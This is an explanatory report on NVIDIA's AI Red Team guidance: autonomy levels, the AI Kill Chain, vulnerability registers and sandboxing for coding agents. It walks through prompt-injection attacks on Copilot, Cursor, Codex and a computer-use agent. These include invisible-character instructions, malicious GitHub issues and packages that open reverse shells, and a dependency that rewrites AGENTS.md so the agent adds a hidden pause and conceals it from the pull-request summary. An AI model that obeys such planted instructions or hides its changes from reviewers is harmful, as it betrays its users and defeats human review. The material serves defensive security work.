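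Their account challenges NVIDIA's claim that weaknesses of models are not discrete, fixable flaws. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, after Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around its safeguards. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic then trained a better filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and a US government centre verified this. This looks much like the repair of an ordinary flaw. NVIDIA could correctly answer that the filter is separate software, so the repair took place around the model. But a customer who rents Claude receives the model and the filter as one service and can change neither. Somebody who downloads an open model such as PaliGemma 2 has to build their own filter, so they need to know which attacks to expect.

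Anthropic also found that weaker models, including some from other companies, could reproduce what Fable 5 had done. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses flaws that several companies' models share. It compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and finds little in common between them. MITRE's form has 53 fields and one of OpenAI's has seven, and developers rarely pass reports on to each other. The paper's own tool can send a single report to several developers and coordinators. It accepts any condition that lets somebody violate a safety or security policy, so evasion would qualify whether or not it counts as a vulnerability. The 49 experts consulted for the paper included one from NVIDIA. Majumdar and colleagues go further in the direction NVIDIA rejects and suggest labelling reports by model, so that Meta could subscribe to every report about Llama 3.3.

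Much of this is compatible with NVIDIA's narrower point about CVE numbers. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* agrees that evasion and poisoning fall outside the CVE system, and concludes that the industry needs another way to share information about them. The disagreement is over whether a record about a model is useful. NVIDIA recommends access controls, monitoring and supply-chain checks. These protect the company that adopts them but give outside researchers no way to report findings about someone else's model. Existing channels cover such findings poorly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a disclosure channel and only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities.

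A non-profit already runs a register of this kind, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which records failures down to specific models and datasets. It started with 40 vulnerabilities from 2022 and 2023, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Majumdar, in *What's New in AVID*, announced 277 new reports in 2026, some of them from NVIDIA's own scanner, garak. But AVID now files every new submission as a "report" and has stopped adding "vulnerabilities", because the field has no agreed definition of an AI vulnerability. This supports NVIDIA's doubts about the word.

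A register would also need a way to rate how serious each entry is. Anthropic has proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Resilient Cyber would prefer a neutral body to own the scale, since developers have an interest in how their own models score. It also points out that the same jailbreak is a much smaller risk in a customer-service chatbot than in a model that can operate a company's live systems. Companies running either system could learn of the weakness from the register, but each would still have to work out what an attacker could do with it.

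## Autonomy levels and the AI kill chain

In 2025 the team released two guides for assessing what an attacker could do to a system built around a language model. The autonomy levels, published in February, classify systems by how freely the model chooses the next step. The AI Kill Chain, published in September, divides an attack into stages and lists what a defender can do at each one.

### Four levels

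According to NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security*, an attacker needs a way to get data into the system and a harmful effect that the data can trigger. The autonomy levels describe how hard it is to find out whether an attacker's data can trigger such an effect.

| Level | What a user's request sets off | NVIDIA's example | Recommended controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One call to one model | A service that hosts a single model | Ordinary security for a web service |
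| 1 | Several calls in an order fixed in advance | A pipeline that screens molecules for drug discovery | Trace the data by hand and order the steps so that untrusted data cannot reach sensitive tools |
| 2 | Several calls, with the model choosing between branches at fixed points | A document-search application for companies | List all routes, isolate or clean untrusted data, and consider asking for approval before sensitive actions |
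| 3 | Any calls the model decides on, until it decides to stop | An agent that analyses vulnerabilities in packaged software | Clean untrusted data, trace it, and consider asking for approval before sensitive actions |

A level 2 system may take different branches for different requests, but it never returns to an earlier step. In a level 3 system, the model works in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next. Level 3 includes agents that operate a computer with the user's permissions.

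### Counting the routes

Suppose the shop's assistant has tools to read product reviews, look up orders and send email. Anyone can hide an instruction in a review, so the designer worries about any route on which the assistant reads a review and later sends an email.

A level 1 assistant uses the tools in one fixed order, so there is one route to check. If the reviews come before the email, the designer can often swap the steps. Suppose a level 2 assistant can skip any tool but always keeps to the order reviews, orders, email. It has seven possible routes: each tool alone, three pairs, and all three together. A level 3 assistant can call any tool at any time, any number of times. It has 3 possible routes with one call, 9 with two and 27 with three, for a total of 39 routes of up to three calls.

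| Maximum number of calls | Level 2 routes | Level 2 routes with an email after a review | Level 3 routes | Level 3 routes with an email after a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 39 | 8 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 1,092 | 645 |

The designer of the level 2 assistant can examine both dangerous routes by hand. At level 3, most routes are already dangerous after six calls, which is a short run for an agent. The count also leaves out differences in which review the assistant reads and what it writes in the email.

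A single rule applied while the agent runs can cover all 645 routes. In taint tracing, the software marks a run as soon as untrusted data enters it, then blocks sensitive tools or asks the user to authorise each use. NVIDIA recommends this for level 3, although it also calls taint tracing at that level "almost intractable" in general. Presumably it means that nobody can work out in advance where the untrusted data will go, since marking a run after the data has entered is easy.

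The mark is crude, though, because the model reads the review together with everything else in its prompt. The software cannot determine whether the review influenced a particular email, so it has to treat every later email as suspect. An assistant that begins each job by reading reviews would need approval for all its emails, and NVIDIA warns that users who face constant requests may approve them without looking. The levels post describes approval for every sensitive tool as a last resort, for systems that can neither clean untrusted data nor trace it.

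### Autonomy and risk

NVIDIA says a higher autonomy level does not by itself mean higher risk. In its early work on agents, the team found most of the risk lay in the tools. It counts a tool as sensitive if it uses the user's authority, for instance to buy something or send an email, or if it changes something physical, such as a thermostat. Without such tools, the main danger is that an attacker makes the system give false information. A fully autonomous agent can therefore be fairly safe if it has no sensitive tools and somebody checks its output before using it. A level 1 system with a payment tool can also be safe if no untrusted text reaches the tool.

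NVIDIA contrasts this with Hugging Face's scale for smolagents, its software for building agents. That scale combines tool power and program complexity in one rating, which makes it quicker to judge a whole system. Rating them separately lets a designer see whether to remove a tool or simplify the workflow.

NVIDIA's company-wide risk assessment does not make this distinction. It counts autonomy as a risk in its own right, so an agent that acts without user approval gets the top rating, MR5, even if its only tool is a calculator. There is some reason for an approval process to be this cautious, because a developer can easily add a tool later.

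### The stages of an attack

In August 2025, Becca Lynch and Rich Harang gave a talk on agents at Black Hat USA. Their slides, Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, contain an early "AI Kill Chain" with only three steps. Untrusted input enters a system, something that an attacker can manipulate (such as a language model) processes it, and the result goes to a tool. They call this the "universal antipattern", meaning a common design that causes trouble. About five weeks later, NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* expanded it to five stages and a loop:

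| Stage | What the attacker does | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | Finds out which data reaches the model, which tools and memory the system has, and how its filters work | Limit who can use the system, remove details from error messages, watch for probing |
| Poison | Puts malicious input where the model will process it | Clean or rephrase incoming data, control what enters shared stores, watch for unusual additions |
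| Hijack | Steers the model's output once the model reads the input | Keep untrusted text and sensitive data in separate calls, check each tool call against the user's request |
| Persist | Leaves instructions in the chat history, memory, shared documents or the agent's plan | Clean data before storing it, let users see and delete memories, record where data came from |
| Iterate and pivot (the loop) | Spreads to other data, changes the agent's goals or makes it fetch new instructions | Restrict tools, keep comparing the agent's plan with the user's request, require approval for wider access |
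| Impact | Gets the system to act, for example by paying money or sending out data | Require approval for sensitive actions, give each tool a narrow function, remove links and scripts from output |

An attacker can skip stages. If the attacker is also the user, as in direct prompt injection, the malicious text may reach only the attacker's own session and not persist after it ends. The poison stage also covers inputs other than text, so the altered traffic light would belong there.

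### One attack from start to finish

NVIDIA applies the chain to an invented attack on a RAG application that answers questions from a company's documents.

During recon, the attacker learns from documentation that the document store contains valuable information behind access controls, and from experiments that it also collects comments from a public developer forum. The application's web page may let formatting carry data out, and the software does not remove certain invisible characters. A person reading a comment would not see text written in these characters, but the language model would. Security researchers call hiding text this way ASCII smuggling.

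To poison the store, the attacker writes a forum comment that contains an invisible instruction, and an automatic process copies the comment in. NVIDIA recommends cleaning public sources first, with a filter for invisible characters and a detector for prompt injection. NVIDIA claims only that a detector would make the attack harder.

The hijack happens when another user asks about the subject of the comment. The application puts the comment and the company's internal documents into the same prompt. The model follows the hidden instruction and encodes the documents in the web address of an image. The attacker does not have to break the access controls, because the application retrieves the documents on behalf of a user who is allowed to read them.

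NVIDIA's remedy is to process the forum text and the internal documents in two separate model calls, so the hijacked call would have no secrets to send out. NVIDIA does not explain how the application should combine the two answers. If another model call merged them, the forum text could again influence how internal data is handled.

Persistence takes no further effort, because the comment remains in the store and can affect anyone who asks a related question. Good logs would help staff find and delete it. The impact comes when the victim's browser loads the image, as in the leaks that the team still finds in chat applications. Two familiar remedies, removing web addresses from the model's answers and setting a content security policy, are the most dependable defences in the example because neither requires anyone to recognise the attack.

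NVIDIA leaves out the loop because it classifies the application as level 1. The attack is still serious, and a designer who traced the single route might overlook it because they did not think of a picture in the chat window as a tool. Lynch and Harang warn developers that they "probably have more 'tools'" than they think, and list displayed answers, stored memories and logs among the places where a model's output can do damage.

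### The older kill chain and a rival

The American defence company Lockheed Martin published the original cyber kill chain in 2011. Pillar Security's *The AI Kill Chain* lists the seven stages of Lockheed Martin's chain: reconnaissance, weaponisation, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. NVIDIA's poison stage roughly combines weaponisation and delivery, while hijack corresponds to exploitation and persist to installation. Command and control, the attacker's continuing contact with the victim's machine, becomes part of the loop.

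The older chain mostly describes an intruder who exploits flaws in software. In NVIDIA's RAG example, the model processes the comment much like any other document, and the hijack begins when a colleague asks an ordinary question. Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, argues that attacks on AI are so compressed that one piece of text can cover the first three stages. It has its own four-step "AI kill chain", so the term doesn't always refer to NVIDIA's version.

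Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, propose seven stages and apply them to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. Unlike NVIDIA, they give jailbreaking its own stage. They also place reconnaissance after the first break-in, because they use the term for a hidden instruction that makes the model report which files and tools it can reach. NVIDIA uses it for the attacker's own preparation, so its advice to limit access and clean up error messages would do little against an instruction already inside the system.

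In about half of the incidents, the attack left something behind for later use, which supports NVIDIA's inclusion of a persist stage. Eleven attacks spread to other agents, users or applications. Only two kept fetching new commands through the model itself, and only one involved reconnaissance from inside. None of the three attacks from 2023 went through four or more of Brodt and colleagues' stages, but 7 of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 since then did. Many of these cases are researchers' demonstrations, so the increase may partly reflect what researchers chose to attempt. Ben Nassi, one of the paper's four authors, also co-wrote three of the studies in the set.

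### What MITRE ATLAS does differently

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is much more detailed than either chain. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version had 15 tactics (the attacker's goals), 66 techniques for achieving them and 33 case studies. It also began to grade the evidence for each technique, for example marking one "feasible" if it had worked in a research setting. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports 84 techniques and 42 case studies by November. MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and has extended its coverage of agents (MITRE, 2026).

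NVIDIA's chain has no list of techniques and no grades of evidence, but it is short enough for a developer to remember in a design meeting. The chain and ATLAS would work well together. An assessor could use the chain to find the stage at which an attack should be easiest to stop, then search ATLAS for known techniques to test there. NVIDIA's post does not link its stages to ATLAS entries, so the assessor would have to match them. In February, MITRE (2026) showed that ATLAS can also help find where to stop an attack. It mapped attacks on the autonomous agent OpenClaw to ATLAS and used the result to identify chokepoints, which are techniques that the attackers relied on.

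### The two maxims

"Assume prompt injection" adapts an older security principle, "assume breach", which tells designers to plan as if an intruder were already inside. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* explains that if a model decides which tools an agent uses, designers should assume that an attacker can control the model's output and everything that follows from it. *NVIDIA Demonstrates AI Agent Exploits* (Witts, 2025) adds, from the August talk, that a system that can withstand a manipulated answer can also withstand an ordinary mistake by the model.

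The maxim means that designers cannot rely on a tool to refuse malicious requests, not that every injection succeeds. In the team's demonstrations, the coding tool Cursor refused one malicious request, but a better disguised one worked.

The other maxim is to give a system as little autonomy as the task allows. The slides say "Minimize autonomy wherever possible", and Conference Intel's online summary of the talk, *From Prompts to Pwns*, words it as "least autonomy is the new least privilege", a reference to the rule that each user or program should get only the access it needs. NVIDIA prefers predefined workflows. If a task needs more freedom, the company wants a person to approve sensitive actions, and if nobody can supervise the agent, it wants the agent isolated from sensitive tools and information.

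This is in slight tension with the claim that autonomy is not the same as risk. The two are compatible if lower autonomy is meant to make a system with sensitive tools easier to check. For an agent without such tools, following the maxim reduces usefulness and adds little security. A shop assistant restricted to seven routes also cannot look up the orders again when an email reply raises a new question.

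In *LLMs + Coding Agents = Security Nightmare*, Gary Marcus and Nathan Hamiel call the team's advice good as far as it goes. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and AI critic, and Hamiel led the AI track at the conference where the team spoke. They compare the advice to telling people in an expensive part of Paris to lock their doors, since determined thieves may still get in. They would prefer that developers not use coding agents at all, but doubt many will abstain. The comparison best fits filters and approval requests. Removing a tool is a stronger measure because an attacker can't make the agent use a tool it doesn't have.

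### What the guides add, and whether they help

The 2023 chart shows where a flaw falls in a system's life cycle, but not how an attacker moves from one flaw to another. The kill chain describes that sequence, and the autonomy levels indicate how much work it will take to trace the possible routes. Both also cover defence, whereas the chart mainly organises what testers examine.

The autonomy levels and the kill chain cover less ground than the red team's assessment chart. An assistant can show an employee a badly protected salary spreadsheet without any poisoned input, so that failure doesn't fit naturally into the kill chain. Neither do bias, unequal performance, or many attempts to copy a model through its answers.

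No published study appears to test whether either guide helps assessors find more flaws or find them faster. NVIDIA's RAG attack is a hypothetical example. Brodt and colleagues sorted known incidents into the stages of their own kill chain, but this shows only that the stages can describe attacks. A direct test would give two groups of assessors the same application, give only one group the kill chain, and compare what they found.

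The levels need a simpler check, which is whether different assessors give the same system the same level. NVIDIA's own examples suggest that they might not. It lists its document-search application for companies as level 2, but puts the document-search application in the kill chain example at level 1. The two may differ, since an application that always searches is level 1 and one that lets the model decide whether to search is level 2, but an assessor would have to look at the code to know.

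NVIDIA has run larger experiments on a different classification of agent risks. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* describes work with the security company Lakera AI that tested this classification on one of NVIDIA's research assistants and released more than 10,000 records of attacks and defences. That work does not test the autonomy levels or the kill chain. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* from July 2026, the red team's review of the agents it had assessed, recommends many of the same controls but mentions neither by name.

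## Attacks on AI coding tools and the sandboxing guidance

A coding agent reads a software project, edits the code and runs commands to test its changes. It usually works with the developer's own permissions, so anyone who gains control of it can read the developer's saved passwords and change the developer's files. Most coding agents are at level 3, the highest of the team's autonomy levels. Lynch and Harang attacked several of these tools in their August 2025 talk, where they told developers to assume prompt injection. NVIDIA wrote up one group of the attacks that October.

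### The 2025 demonstrations

All the attacks begin when the user asks an ordinary question or gives the tool a routine job, and the tool brings in something an outsider wrote.

Microsoft Copilot, the only office assistant among the targets, draws on a user's email and documents to answer questions. In the attack, an outsider sends an email containing an instruction that concerns only payroll. When an employee later asks where to find payroll information, Copilot asks them to sign in again by typing their email address and password into the chat. It then gives a plausible answer, formatted so that the password is sent to the attacker's server as part of a web address. According to Witts, Microsoft responded by removing outside web addresses from Copilot's answers, but researchers at Aim Labs later found ways around this.

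Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. Lynch and Harang hid instructions for the agent in a source code comment and in the project's rules file, where developers write standing instructions for it. A person reading the altered rules file sees only a short request to write secure code, because the rest of the text is in invisible characters. The slides show three versions of the attack. The first made the agent add a marker to every file it edited. The second put an image address at the start of each chat, which could carry data out. Cursor normally asks the user before it runs anything, so the third told the agent to run a chosen command and invent an excuse for it.

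The remaining two attacks went through GitHub, where many developers share code. On a public project, anyone can open an issue (a problem report) or a pull request (a proposed code change). Cursor had given its agent standing instructions to read both. The team set up a fake Python library called PyCronos and an attacker's account with a similar name. It then prepared a script that opens a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine through which the attacker can type commands, and disguised the script until it got past Windows Defender's basic protections.

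For the first GitHub attack, the team opened an issue claiming that the PyCronos library's Windows support was broken and that running a certain command would reproduce the error. The library had no Windows support, and the command downloaded and ran the attacker's script. The team then asked Anthropic's demo computer-use agent, which operates a computer by looking at screenshots, to help with the project's open issues. The agent found the issue, copied the command from the screen and ran it, giving the attacker a shell. Cursor, given the same issue, warned the user about the command and refused to run it.

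The second attack hid the download command in a script that runs when a Python package is installed. The team opened a pull request that added the package to the project's list of dependencies (the outside libraries a program needs). When a user asked Cursor to review the open pull requests, it installed everything on the list to test the changes, which again gave the attacker a shell. The attack worked with auto-run turned on, a Cursor feature that lets the agent run commands without asking.

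Cursor's refusal therefore depended on the wording of the request. It caught a command that openly downloaded a script, but developers install a project's dependencies every day. Another slide suggests that nobody can predict exactly what an agent will install. After failing to install a package from one GitHub address, an agent tried a similarly named address without asking the user, and Lynch and Harang could have put anything there.

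Cursor lets companies disable auto-run or restrict it to a list of approved commands, and it lets users run agents in containers on Cursor's servers. The approved list would not have helped against the package if it included the install command, which most developers would want to allow. Anthropic had already published its demonstration agent with a warning that prompt injection was possible and that people should use it only in an isolated environment, so that result mainly shows what happens when someone ignores the warning. The team reports no success rates for any of the demonstrations.

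Attacks through GitHub still worked a year later. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that researchers compromised workflows built on all three companies' coding agents with a single malicious GitHub issue, and in some cases ran their own code or stole credentials. All three companies released mitigations.

### A dependency that rewrites the agent's instructions

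The AI Red Team reported a way to hijack OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, about six weeks after its launch in May 2025, even though its isolation should have made it harder to attack. At launch, each agent ran in its own cloud container with no internet access, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025). OpenAI loaded the container beforehand with the user's code and its dependencies. The team published the attack in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* in April 2026.

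AGENTS.md is a text file in which a project's developers tell coding agents how to work, for instance which formatting rules to follow. Codex treats the file as trusted. The team tested what happens if a dependency can write to it:

1. A developer has a very small program, in the language Go, that prints "Hello, World!" with the help of an outside library. The team wrote the library itself to play the part of a compromised dependency. Codex downloads it while it sets up the container.
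2. The developer asks Codex to change the greeting to "Hello OpenAI". The agent's internet access is off.
3. The library's code runs during the task. It looks for a setting that exists in Codex's containers, and does nothing if the setting is missing, so it stays quiet on a developer's own computer. In Codex, it writes a new AGENTS.md.
4. The new file claims to overrule the user. It tells the agent to add a five-minute pause to the start of the program, to ignore the changes the user asked for, and to describe its work in the words of the user's request.
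5. Codex adds the pause. It also adds a comment to the code that asks any AI summarising the change not to mention it.
6. Codex opens a pull request whose summary leaves out the pause.

The attack fooled a model twice, first when the coding agent accepted the file and again when the summariser followed the instructions in the comment. Disabling internet access did not stop it, because the malicious code arrived during setup and the result left the container as a pull request, Codex's intended way of delivering its work.

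The demonstration was crude in other ways. The altered program still printed the old greeting, so a developer who ran it or read the changed lines would notice something was wrong. A real attacker would presumably have the agent do the requested work too, and choose a less obvious change than a five-minute wait. The library's published code writes the file only when the program calls it, so something had to run the program before the agent could read the new instructions. NVIDIA describes one program and does not say how often the attack succeeded.

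### Is this worse than any other bad dependency?

The team sent OpenAI its report on 1 July 2025. On 24 July, OpenAI asked what the attack added beyond an ordinary compromised dependency, and whether reviewers would see the change in the diff, the list of altered lines. NVIDIA replied that attackers could use AI to adapt their changes and that people reviewing diffs by hand would miss some of them. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk beyond what a compromised dependency and existing model services already allowed, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this "a fair assessment" but maintains that coding agents add a new dimension to the old risk.

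OpenAI's reading is strong on access. The attacker has to get malicious code into the project first, and that code can already do a great deal. The library in the demonstration was part of the program, so it could have paused for five minutes whenever somebody ran the program, without involving Codex. It could also have edited the source files directly. To tailor those edits to each project, an attacker could use a script that sends the code to a language model, at least on a machine with an internet connection.

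Hijacking the agent still gives the attacker some advantages. A pause that Codex has written into the project's own code remains even after the developer removes the library, under a summary that gives an innocent reason for the change. Anyone investigating later would find it among the team's approved work. The agent can also adapt its edits to each project inside a container with no internet connection, where a script could not call an outside model. NVIDIA adds that an attacker might use the same route to run code in the automatic checks that GitHub performs on pull requests.

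The risk depends on whether reviewers read the diff or only the summary. A careful reviewer of a three-line program would catch the change, and OpenAI's documentation tells users to review Codex's output. But a reviewer with thirty pull requests from agents to check in a morning may well rely on the summaries. NVIDIA therefore recommends security agents that check pull requests before a person sees them. These agents are also language models that read the code and its comments, so a comment that kept the change out of the summary might also keep a security agent from flagging it. NVIDIA also recommends fixing the exact version of each dependency, which seems more dependable because it prevents a new malicious release from entering the project automatically.

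A later finding weakens OpenAI's premise that the attacker must already be running code. Waizman (2026), in *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md*, tested the version of Codex that runs on a developer's own machine, in a mode that never asks for approval. He put an instruction in a project's AGENTS.md to copy the user's Amazon cloud credentials to a temporary folder before every task. When he asked Codex to say hello, it copied the file before replying. The attacker needs only a public project that somebody downloads. This mode blocks network access by default, so the credentials would have stayed on the machine unless the user had allowed network access. Current versions refuse this particular instruction, but Waizman doubts that the fix covers disguised ones. His employer, Backslash Security, sells protection for coding agents.

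Both companies seem to be right, but about different questions. OpenAI was deciding whether the report showed a flaw in its product, and the container did contain the attack as designed. NVIDIA was describing what companies should now watch, and a text file that changes what an agent does deserves the same care as a program. OpenAI could easily have made AGENTS.md read-only during a task. OpenAI's later *Agent approvals & security* lists three settings folders that local Codex cannot change even inside the project, but the list does not include AGENTS.md.

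### Why asking the user does not work

Coding tools usually ask the user to approve each risky action. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from January 2026, argues that this safeguard fails because people who have to approve many actions begin to approve them without reading. The team offered no measurements, but Anthropic has since published some for its coding agent, Claude Code.

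According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests, but that rate alone is not very informative because most requests are for harmless commands. In a better test, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. The text of one permission request in each session was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

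The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing approvals with an automatic classifier, which it says blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% within the same kind of session is what one would expect from habituation, and it is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests, so people apparently do read requests that are rare and important enough.

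Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips all checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This is why NVIDIA rejects lasting approvals. In its example, a developer has a good reason to let an agent edit a startup file once. If that approval stays in force, an attacker's instruction can later plant code in the same file without another prompt.

NVIDIA recommends putting firm limits around the agent and asking the user only about actions that would cross them. Users then get fewer requests, and each one is more likely to deserve attention. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reported that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use.

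### The three mandatory controls

The team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents:

- *Network egress*: the sandbox blocks connections except to a short list of approved addresses. An attacker then cannot open a reverse shell or send out files. NVIDIA also wants address lookups restricted to trusted servers, since an attacker can smuggle data out in the lookups themselves.
- *No writes outside the workspace*: the agent may change files in the project folder and nowhere else. Some files in a developer's home folder run automatically whenever a new terminal opens, and others determine where common tools send data. Changing them would let an attacker escape the sandbox or remain after the task ends.
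- *No writes to configuration files, wherever they are*: the agent may not change the files that configure agents, even inside the project folder. These include rules files such as AGENTS.md, and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain moments. Hooks often run outside the sandbox, and a malicious hook in a shared project reaches everyone who downloads it.

The third control is the strictest. The user can approve a network connection to an unfamiliar address, but cannot approve a change by the agent to its own configuration. The user has to edit that file by hand.

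NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the limits, because a coding tool can inspect only the commands it starts. If the tool lets the agent run the project's tests, and the tests start a second program that contacts an attacker, the tool never inspects that program. An operating-system sandbox applies to every program that starts inside it. Similarly, a rule that only stopped the agent's editing tool from changing AGENTS.md would not have prevented the Codex attack, because the library wrote the file.

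The guidance then sorts permissions into four tiers. The first covers files that a company forbids its agents to touch, even if the user approves. The second lets the agent freely read and write in the project folder, except for configuration files. The third allows specific exceptions, such as reading one key that the agent needs to fetch code. The fourth denies everything else unless the user approves the specific action.

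### Which control stops which attack

NVIDIA does not report repeating its demonstrations with the controls in place. The matches below are deductions from how each attack worked.

| Attack | Mandatory control that would stop it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Command in a GitHub issue (Anthropic's demonstration agent) | Egress blocks the reverse shell | The download may succeed if the list allows GitHub |
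| Malicious package in a pull request (Cursor) | Egress blocks the reverse shell | The package's code still runs in the project folder |
| Hidden command in a rules file (Cursor) | None stops the agent from reading the file | Egress and the write limits restrict what the command can do |
| Hidden image address in a rules file (Cursor) | Egress, if it covers the editor as well as the agent's commands | The image loads in the editor |
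| Library that writes AGENTS.md (Codex) | The block on configuration files | A comment in the code could still carry instructions |
| AGENTS.md that copies credentials (Waizman) | Egress keeps the copy on the machine | The agent can still read the credentials |
| Email about payroll (Microsoft Copilot) | None, since the attack happens in the chat | Removing links and images from answers would help |

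Egress control is the most useful of the three against the 2025 demonstrations, because most of them ended with a connection to the attacker. But the list of approved addresses has to be narrow. The team had stored its malicious script on GitHub, which developers need all the time. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* offers Codex users a ready-made list for downloading dependencies, which includes GitHub and the main Python package site. With that list, the script would have downloaded, and only the later connection to the attacker's machine would have failed. Users can also allow only requests that fetch data, which makes it harder to send a stolen file to an attacker's GitHub account. The page warns about this type of attack with an example in which an issue asks the agent to run a script that leaks the project's latest change.

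Of the three controls, only the block on configuration files would have stopped the Codex attack, by protecting a file that the library had no good reason to change. It cannot help when the malicious file comes with the project, as in the two Cursor attacks on the rules file and in Waizman's test. NVIDIA acknowledges a form of this gap by listing malicious hooks that arrive from outside among the risks that remain with all three controls in place.

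Waizman's attack also gets past the limit on writes. Codex counts temporary folders as part of the workspace, so the attack could copy the credentials there. It could also read them, because the sandbox limited only where Codex could write.

None of the controls protects the quality of the code, so the developer still has to review it. The January guidance leaves out risks from inaccurate or manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. The pause in the Go program was manipulated output. If an attacker uses only text in a code comment to persuade an agent to write a subtle flaw, the sandbox has nothing to block, because the agent stays inside its workspace, contacts nobody and changes no configuration file.

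### Recommended controls and their cost

Six further controls address risks that the mandatory ones do not cover. NVIDIA discusses the drawbacks of some of them, and the other drawbacks below follow from what each control requires of a developer.

| Recommended control | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block reads outside the workspace | Theft of keys and documents from the rest of the machine | Someone has to list the outside files the agent needs |
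| Sandbox the whole editor, including hooks and add-ons | Attacks through parts of the tool that run outside the sandbox | Add-ons that expect full access may stop working |
| Run the agent in a virtual machine | Escape through a flaw in the kernel, the core of the operating system that most sandboxes share with the host | Slower start and some extra computing |
| Ask again for every exception | Reuse of an old approval by an attacker | More questions |
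| Give the agent only the credentials for its current task | Use of a developer's other accounts | Someone has to set up a service that issues short-lived credentials |
| Destroy or rebuild the sandbox regularly | A build-up of old code and passwords | Repeated setup |

The fourth control is in tension with the argument about habituation, because asking every time produces more requests than remembering an answer. It works only if the other limits fit the developer's normal work well enough that exceptions are rare. A company that blocks too much will train its developers to approve requests without reading them, and one that approves too many addresses gives up much of the protection. NVIDIA's advice on virtual machines is easier to accept. The company says their overhead is often modest compared with the time the agent already spends waiting for the language model.

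The block on configuration files is also inconvenient, because developers have to update AGENTS.md themselves as a project changes and may prefer to have the agent do it. This inconvenience seems minor, since a developer who writes the file by hand also reads it.

Vendors disagree about how much of this work users will accept. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because somebody has to configure each new capability. Anthropic instead uses a classifier that judges each action. This demands less of the user, but by Anthropic's own figures the classifier missed about one in ten of the dangerous commands in the test, and an attacker can try to influence the model's judgement. NVIDIA's limits are blunter and do not depend on judging intentions. The two approaches can be combined by running a classifier on actions inside a sandbox.

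Some recommended controls may be difficult to apply even for a willing user. *Introduction and Control Model*, Duke University's guide to Codex, warns that as of April 2026 Duke staff found that Codex could read almost any file on a computer whatever the settings, even though OpenAI's documentation described read access as configurable. A company that wants to limit reads would then have to run the whole tool in a virtual machine or container that holds only the project.

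### Who has adopted the advice

The clearest example of the guidance being used outside NVIDIA is Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows*, an article the university's IT service published for developers in May 2026. It credits the NVIDIA AI Red Team and presents the three mandatory controls as "non-negotiables". It also repeats the six recommended controls, the four tiers and the warning about habituation. Dartmouth adds no tests of its own, and the article does not show how many of its developers follow the rules.

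Makers of coding agents have adopted similar controls, though not necessarily because of NVIDIA. Anthropic introduced its sandbox in October 2025, before the guidance appeared, and gave a good reason for limiting access to both files and the network. Without network limits, a hijacked agent can send out the files it reads, and without file limits, it can change the system to get network access.

OpenAI (2026) described in May how it runs Codex inside the company. Its administrators set rules that employees cannot override, and Codex can reach only expected addresses unless somebody approves a new one. These restrictions resemble NVIDIA's first control and the company-wide prohibitions in its tiers. But OpenAI lets an employee approve a type of action for a whole session and uses a second model to approve low-risk requests automatically, while NVIDIA wants a person to confirm every exception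 each time.

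## Six months of testing AI agents, 2026

The January 2026 guidance covered coding tools on a developer's own machine. Over roughly the next six months, the team assessed a wider range of agents, from simple coding tools to digital assistants that run continuously. NVIDIA published its review of what had gone wrong on 30 July. Most of the agents were connected to a chat service, so an employee could message one as if it were a colleague. Such an agent might read a bug report, write and test a fix, submit it, and ask a person to check it.

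The review reports that exploitable agents usually had the same four failures, whatever software their developers had used. It doesn't give the number of agents the team tested or broke into, so readers cannot tell how many withstood the attacks.

### Four recurring failures

The most common failure was an agent that took instructions from too many people. The team found several that held one employee's credentials and answered anybody on the company's internal network. If a sales manager connects such an agent to her email and customer database, then adds it to the company chat, any colleague can use her access by asking the agent, and so can an intruder who has taken over one employee's account. The team could often also copy the credentials and use them elsewhere. NVIDIA wants each agent to answer only named users, with no more permission than the person asking has. Agents that ignored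 unauthorised users were much harder to test. But this control does little against indirect injection, where an authorised user asks the agent to read an email that an attacker wrote.

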